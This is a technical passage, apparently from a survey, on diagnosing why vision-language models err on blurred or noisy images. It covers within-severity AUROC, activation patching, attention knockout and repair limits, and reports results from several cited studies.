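With results pooled across severities, accuracy is 24 points higher when entropy is low, and entropy predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.64. Within each severity, however, entropy does not predict correctness. Severity is a confounder because heavy damage both raises entropy and causes errors. Pooling can also hide a real relationship. If damage lowers entropy, as Xing and colleagues report for relative attention, heavily damaged images will have low entropy and many errors. Pooling them with less damaged images could then cancel out a link between high entropy and errors that exists within each severity.

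The solution is to compare right and wrong answers only at the same severity. If severity $k$ has $r_k$ right answers, $w_k$ wrong ones and an AUROC of $A_k$, the combined score is

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_k r_k w_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k w_k}$$

In the example, the mild images give 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the heavy ones give 50 × 50 = 2,500. The AUROC is 0.5 in both groups, so the combined score is also 0.5. Blur and noise need separate groups, even if they lower accuracy by the same amount.

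The score for each answer should be the change from the same question's clean image:

$$\Delta H_{ik}=H_{ik}-H_{i0}$$

where $H_{ik}$ is the entropy for question $i$ at severity $k$, and $H_{i0}$ is its entropy on the clean image. Suppose blur raises entropy from 4.5 to 4.6 nats in a crowded street and from 2.0 to 3.0 in a photograph with a plain background. The street has the higher entropy after blurring, but attention spread much more in the other photograph. Using changes also avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' correlation between entropy and accuracy, which compared different scenes. An investigator can calculate the change in the evidence share, $\Delta s_E$, and in the image attention share, $\Delta S$, the same way. Of the three, $\Delta s_E$ matters most for misplaced attention.

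The full test would go as follows:

- Select questions that the model answers correctly with the clean image and incorrectly with a blank one.
- Run each question on the clean image and at several severities, with the same token, layers and heads, and remove attention sinks from both maps.
- At each severity, calculate how well $\Delta s_E$, $\Delta S$ and $\Delta H$ separate broken answers from kept ones, and combine the results with the formula above.
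- Estimate the uncertainty by resampling photographs, keeping all the questions and severities for a photograph together.

Like severity, the size of the evidence may be a confounder. Blur with $\sigma = 6$ pixels may erase a small bus number but leave a large one readable. If the small number also loses more attention, a fall in the evidence share would accompany errors only because both depend on size. The investigator can divide the questions by the size of the evidence or, for text, by the estimated contrast left in the strokes. The type of question also matters, since Mann and colleagues' examples suggest that focus is less important for questions about the whole scene.

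The test needs more broken answers than a small study is likely to produce. With 20 broken and 15 kept answers, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.10, so a measured value of 0.65 would be compatible with guessing. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

It is also worth checking whether attention adds anything to simpler predictors, such as the probability of the answer. For an answer with probability $P_{ik}$, one way is to fit

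$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{broken})}{\Pr(\text{kept})}=a_k+b\,\Delta s_{E,ik}+c\,\log P_{ik}$$

The constant $a_k$ absorbs the average effect of each severity. If $b$ is clearly negative, losing attention on the evidence is associated with more errors, even among answers with the same probability at the same severity. A hidden-state probe can replace the probability, as long as the investigator trains it on different photographs from the ones it is applied to. Otherwise, it could learn to recognise a photograph at one severity and reuse what it learned at another.

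A negative $b$ would be consistent with misplaced attention causing the errors, but also with lost content causing them, since blur that erases the digits can also reduce attention to them. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the attention or the content and checking whether the right answer returns.

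## Finding the cause of an error by restoring clean states

Activation patching puts part of the clean run back into the blurred run and checks whether the model answers 42 again.

### Patching one run with states from another

For the bus photograph, the procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean photograph and save the image tokens' vectors at a chosen layer. The model answers 42.
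2. Run it on the blurred copy with the same question. It answers 47.
3. Run it on the blurred copy again, but replace the vectors of some or all image tokens at that layer with the saved clean ones. The later layers run normally.

If $S$ is the set of tokens to restore, the state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ in the third run is

$$\tilde h_{\ell,i}=\begin{cases}h^{c}_{\ell,i} & i\in S\\ h^{d}_{\ell,i} & i\notin S\end{cases}$$

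where $c$ marks the clean run and $d$ the degraded one. If the answer returns to 42, the clean states of the tokens in $S$ are sufficient to repair the error.

A bug in the code can look like a negative result, because the answer also stays at 47 if the states are never replaced. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for such bugs in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, which reports the most direct experiments on degraded images so far. They checked that setting the states at each patched location to zero changed at least one answer, and that restoring every token at the earliest location reproduced the clean answer.

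### Restoring clean states and inserting degraded ones

The reverse experiment inserts states from the blurred run into the clean run. If the model's answer then changes from 42 to 47, the clean states at that layer were necessary for the right answer.

A token's clean state can be sufficient to correct an answer without being necessary for a correct answer. Suppose that in the clean run, the question's tokens have already copied the number 42 from the image by layer 12. Inserting blurred image tokens at that layer then doesn't change the answer, because the question's tokens still contain 42. But restoring clean image tokens in the blurred run can still correct the answer if later layers read from the image tokens again.

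In the language model, the two experiments overlap more than they seem to. The prompt consists of a prefix $P$ before the image, the image tokens $I$ and the text tokens $T$ after them. The prefix is identical in both runs because it cannot attend to the image. Inserting all the degraded image states into the clean run gives

$$[P,\ I_d,\ T_c]$$

and so does restoring all the clean text states in the degraded run. As Bhutani and colleagues point out, these are the same intervention and must give the same answers. Testing whether the whole set of image tokens is necessary therefore adds no evidence beyond restoring the text tokens.

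### Attention knockout

Attention knockout removes a connection between tokens without directly editing their states. To stop text token $i$ from reading image token $j$, the investigator sets the attention score from $i$ to $j$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The corresponding attention weight becomes zero, and token $i$'s other attention weights increase.

To find out when the model no longer needs to attend to the image, the investigator stops all text tokens from attending to any image tokens from layer $\ell$ onwards. If $\ell$ is the first layer, the model has to answer without the image. At a late enough $\ell$, the text tokens already contain the image information needed for the answer, so the answer stays the same. The attention cutoff is the earliest $\ell$ at which at least half of the answers that depend on the image stay the same.

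A model may normally use a connection even if its answer stays the same after that connection is blocked, because it may have switched to another route. Qwen3-VL-4B did this when Salazar and colleagues blocked its last token. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to natural images lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 34.9 percentage points for spatial relations but by only 2.7 points for object recognition.

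### How few tokens repair an answer

Bhutani and colleagues studied seven open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on the clean image and incorrectly on the degraded one, with degradation strengths aimed at the 15-point accuracy loss described earlier. In five of the models, they tested how many image tokens they had to restore under blur, noise, low light, JPEG compression and downsampling. They ranked the tokens by

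$$r_i=\big\langle h^{c}_i-h^{d}_i,\ \nabla_{h^{d}_i}\log p(a_c)\big\rangle$$

where $a_c$ is the answer on the clean image. This multiplies the change in a token's state by the sensitivity of the answer to that state, and so estimates how much restoring the token would help. The table gives the number of tokens needed to repair half as many answers as restoring all of them did.

| Model | Early encoder: ranked | Early encoder: random | After connector: ranked | After connector: random |
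|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.6 | 126.5 | 11.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.2 | 150.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |

Restoring 12 to 23 ranked tokens was enough in the encoder, while random orders required four to fifteen times as many. The number drops further after the connector, partly because most of these models merge neighbouring tokens there. The fifth model, Gemma 4 12B, has no vision encoder. It required 22.2 ranked tokens or 53.1 random ones at the first language-model layer where restoration worked well.

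The damage that matters is therefore concentrated in relatively few tokens, but the ranking does not show that those tokens were the most damaged. For the two Qwen models, ranking encoder tokens by gradient size alone, which ignores how much each token changed, needed even fewer tokens (11.1 and 14.8). *Where To Look?* also found that the important tokens need not lie on the object.

"Half" here means half of the repairable errors. Each encoder model had 745 combinations of image and degradation, and restoring every token repaired 13.7% to 19.7% of them. The share was low mainly because most of the other combinations weren't new errors. Restoring only the 16 highest-ranked tokens repaired 24% to 47% of the repairable errors.

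### Where restoration stops working

Bhutani and colleagues then took images degraded by blur, noise and low light and restored all the image tokens at successively later layers of the language model. On MMBench, with 61 to 85 different images per model, this repaired 92% to 100% of errors at the first layer tested and 0% to 2% at the last. Restoring the text tokens instead repaired 1% to 3% of errors at the first layer and 99% to 100% at the last.

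The design nearly guarantees the high early figure, because the two runs differ only in their image tokens at the input to the language model, so restoring all of those tokens there recreates the clean run. The depth at which restoration fails is more informative. Bhutani and colleagues define the repair limit as the point where restoring the image tokens repairs fewer than half as many errors as it does at the connector's input. The table compares this limit with the attention cutoff and with the layer from which restoring the text tokens repairs half of the errors. Decimals come from interpolating between layers.

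| Model and benchmark | Layers | Text restoration works from | Attention cutoff | Repair limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 32 | 8.71 | 10.09 | 10.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMBench | 28 | 12.33 | 12.94 | 14.09 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMBench | 48 | 22.04 | 22.25 | 26.39 |
| Gemma 4 12B, GQA | 48 | – | 22.64 | 22.37 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMBench | 36 | 14.10 | – | 17.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMBench | 32 | 9.57 | – | 12.95 |
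| Idefics3-8B, MMBench | 32 | 8.57 | – | 10.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, MMBench | 40 | 13.13 | – | 15.60 |

Every model has a few layers, between those listed in the third and last columns, where restoring either the clean image tokens or the clean text tokens is enough to correct the answer. Bhutani and colleagues call these layers the redundancy band.

They had decided in advance to treat the attention cutoff and repair limit as equivalent if the confidence interval for their difference stayed within two layers. LLaVA met this standard for all three degradations. Its figures aren't entirely consistent, because the separate cutoffs for blur, noise and low light average 9.46, not 10.09, but each is still within two layers of the repair limit. For Qwen2-VL, the gap was about one layer and the result was inconclusive.

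Gemma has the only large gap, about four layers on MMBench. Its attention cutoff there is almost the same as the layer from which text restoration works, which makes sense because both measure when the text tokens hold enough information to answer. For the next four layers, the text tokens no longer need the image, but clean image tokens can still correct them. The interval for the gap was entirely above two layers for two of the three degradations, and there was no sign of a gap on GQA, so the gap may depend on the questions as well as the model.

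The repair limit also helps to choose layers for attention maps. Changing the image tokens after this limit has little effect on most answers, so attention to those tokens in later layers is unlikely to explain the errors. LLaVA-1.5's limit is near layer 10, but *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that most of its attention goes to the image in layers 20 to 27. That study used descriptions, while the repair limit was measured on multiple-choice questions, so layers 20 to 27 may matter more when the model describes a picture.

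The repair limit varied little with the type of degradation. Within a model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench and 1.10 on GQA. An investigator can estimate the limit without degraded images by replacing a clean image's tokens with those of a plain grey image at successive layers and finding where the answers stop changing. On MMBench, this method predicted the limit of a model left out of the fit with an average error of 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 when assuming that the limit falls at the same relative depth in every model. On GQA, the method's advantage over that assumption disappeared when Bhutani and colleagues defined the limit by a 25% threshold instead of 50%.

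### Repair without the clean image

A clean copy is rarely available outside an experiment, so Bhutani and colleagues also used Restormer, an image-restoration model, to denoise images without the originals. Denoising corrected 56.5% of LLaVA's repairable errors (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 70.1% of Qwen2-VL's (58% to 80%). Patching in the states from the denoised images before the repair limit corrected 39.1% for LLaVA and 68.7% for Qwen2-VL. After the limit, it corrected 0% and 9.0%.

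These corrections suggest that many of the noisy images still contained enough information for the right answer, perhaps when combined with what Restormer had learned about how clean images look, but that the models failed to use it. However, some answers may have been near ties that any change to the image could have flipped, so a stronger test would also apply an equally large change that removes no noise.

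These results come from one preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated them. They also cover only synthetic damage, fixed prompts and multiple-choice answers. Bhutani and colleagues also tested 543 photographs taken in real low light, but these had no clean versions to patch from. When they replaced the image tokens with those of a grey image, the answers stopped depending on the image more than two layers earlier for the dark photographs than for the clean benchmark images. The scenes and the task also differed, so darkness may not be the reason.

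The multiple-choice format could matter even more. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers in the prompt moved some of the information for object recognition into the text tokens. With open questions, restoring the image tokens remained effective through most of the network. The repair limit may therefore be much later for an open question such as "What number is on the front of the bus?" than for the same question with four options.

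### Choosing the corrupted baseline

Patching always compares two inputs, and the result depends on the choice of the second. When Salazar and colleagues swapped text-token states between natural images, few recognition answers followed the copied states. When they instead copied text states from a normal image into a run on pure noise, the model answered correctly 81.9% of the time, and this rose to 91.7% when a black or white image replaced the noise.

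Salazar and colleagues attribute the difference to competition. Another natural image provides its own answer through the image tokens, but with noise there is no such answer, so the model falls back on the text tokens. The noise baseline therefore shows what the model can do when the image is useless, rather than what it normally does. A moderately blurred image probably lies between the two because it still supplies some evidence.

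*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) pairs images that differ in one meaningful property instead of adding noise. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares each image with a copy in which an inpainting model has removed the object. These baselines are better for finding where a model processes a particular object. Explaining errors caused by blur requires the blurred image as the baseline, but a second image pair can be used to check what the patch transfers.

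Suppose a researcher patches a blurred photograph of bus 42 with states from a clean photograph of bus 17, taken from the same position. If the patch transfers the number, the model's answer should become 17. If the answer returns to 42, the patch probably only removed a disturbance that had kept the model from using the blurred photograph. Patching with states from a clean photograph of bus 42 can't distinguish these possibilities, because the answer would be 42 either way.

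### Information that is present but not used

Restoration can repair an error even when the degraded run already contains the necessary information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models make errors despite having encoded the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 ordinary photographs. They then decoded the image tokens into words at every layer and trained a probe to detect whether the right word, such as "red", outranked its competitors at the object's location. This probe and a second one for the object itself together distinguished correct from incorrect attributes with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

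The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu\ \geq\ 1-\frac{\Pr(\text{not detected})}{\Pr(\text{not detected after adding noise to the object})}$$

Both probabilities are shares of the model's original errors. If we assume that the probes miss evidence no more often on noisy objects than when the evidence is truly absent, the bound gives at least 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

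These high shares may not hold for damaged images. As Veikherman and colleagues increased the noise on the object from 0% to 90%, the share of LLaVA's original errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, and its error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. Loss of content therefore becomes a more plausible explanation as damage increases. But the evidence share covers only questions the model already got wrong on the clean images, so these figures don't show what caused the new errors.

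They also increased every text token's attention to the object at every layer, to test directly whether misplaced attention caused the errors. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of those without it. Misplaced attention may have caused some of the corrected errors, but most errors with detectable evidence remained despite the added attention. The 12% could include cases where the probes missed the evidence or the answer changed for unrelated reasons. Applying the same increase to a random region would help distinguish these explanations.

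Other evidence for unused information is weaker. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) decoded the middle layers of three models at the last text token. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the models' errors on POPE, the right answer was the top prediction in at least one of those layers. But POPE's only answers are "yes" and "no", and the middle layers predicted "yes" in 95% to 100% of the cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but predicted "no" in under 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that tend to predict "yes" regardless of the image would produce the same pattern.

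*Encoded but Disconnected* also copied states from images with the opposite answer, one token position at a time. At most one answer in 50 changed at any layer and position, so the study concludes that the encoded answer does not drive the final one. The small effect may instead be due to patching only one position at a time. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, while patching the full sequence gave very different results. The size of Zhang's largest sweep is also unclear, because it is given as 12,600 runs but the listed layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800.

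Bhutani and colleagues found better evidence that information a probe can read can be irrelevant to the model's answer. At the deepest layer tested, probes on the image tokens were 79% to 89% as accurate for degraded images as for clean ones, but restoring those tokens to their clean states repaired at most 1.2% of errors. A probe's success on late image tokens therefore doesn't show that the model could still use the information the probe found.

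*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B suppressed a false signal in some images and amplified it in others. The researchers used adversarial perturbations and did no patching, so for blur or noise the result is only a hypothesis to test.

### Separating attention weights from content

The restoration experiments show that damage to the image tokens is enough to cause the errors, since nothing else differs between the runs. But the tokens' lost content may not be the cause, because restoring a token restores its key as well as its value, and the key affects how much attention the token receives.

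Combining the attention weights from one run with the values from the other can separate these effects. Suppose a head reads the bus number from one token, and its output is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the value favours 42. The rest of the model favours 47 by 1.0, so the head has to contribute more than 1.0 for the model to answer 42. The two columns below show invented cases that share the same clean output and the same degraded output, but the cause of the error differs.

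| Weights and values | Lost content | Misplaced attention |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.50 × 6 = 3.0 | 0.50 × 6 = 3.0 |
| Both degraded | 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 |
| Clean weights, degraded values | 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.50 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Degraded weights, clean values | 0.20 × 6 = 1.2 | 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 |

Restoring the whole token repairs the answer whether the content was lost or attention was misplaced. Restoring only the clean values repairs it only in the first case, and restoring only the clean attention weights repairs it only in the second. Other errors might require restoring both, or restoring either one might be enough.

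The contributions of weights and values don't simply add up. With $\alpha$ for the weight and $v$ for the value,

$$\alpha^c v^c-\alpha^d v^d=(\alpha^c-\alpha^d)v^d+\alpha^d(v^c-v^d)+(\alpha^c-\alpha^d)(v^c-v^d)$$

In the lost-content case, the three terms are 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5. More than half of the total change requires both the clean weight and the clean value, so it can't be credited to either one alone. A study should therefore report all four combinations rather than a percentage "due to attention".

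Gandikota and colleagues have used suitable patches on clean images. Their key patch recalculates a head's attention scores for the image tokens with keys from another run and leaves the values unchanged. Their value patch replaces the values and keeps the attention weights. In models that place the image before the question, image tokens affect the text tokens only through their keys and values, so an investigator can save the keys and values from the clean and degraded runs, then process the question with clean keys and degraded values, or the reverse. To check the code, the investigator can use clean keys and values in every layer, which must reproduce the clean answer.

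A text token that has read damaged values in early layers will have a different query later. Copying in the clean attention weights corrects the effect of that query on attention, which swapping in clean keys leaves in place. If swapping the weights repairs more answers than swapping the keys, some of the attention shift came from damaged queries.

No published study appears to have made this swap between clean and degraded images. The closest result is for text. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) gave language models retrieved passages that either supported or conflicted with the instructions for a task, and swapped weights and values between the two runs. Swapping the values within the retrieved passage recovered 52.4% to 84.7% of the full effect, while swapping the weights there recovered much less.

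The result for images may vary between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined attention heads that help determine whether an answer follows the image or prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of these heads' attention on the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the answer followed the image. In PaliGemma, that share hardly changed, and the heads affected the answer through changes in the content of the tokens they attended to. Swapping attention weights might therefore correct more answers in Qwen-VL than in PaliGemma, although the paper did not use degraded images.

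Even if clean values repaired most answers, attention in the encoder could still have caused some of the damage. The language model's values depend on the encoder's output, and blur may have changed which patches the encoder mixed together. To test this, the investigator would need to repeat the swap in the encoder, using clean attention weights with degraded values in every layer, and check whether the model can read the bus number again.
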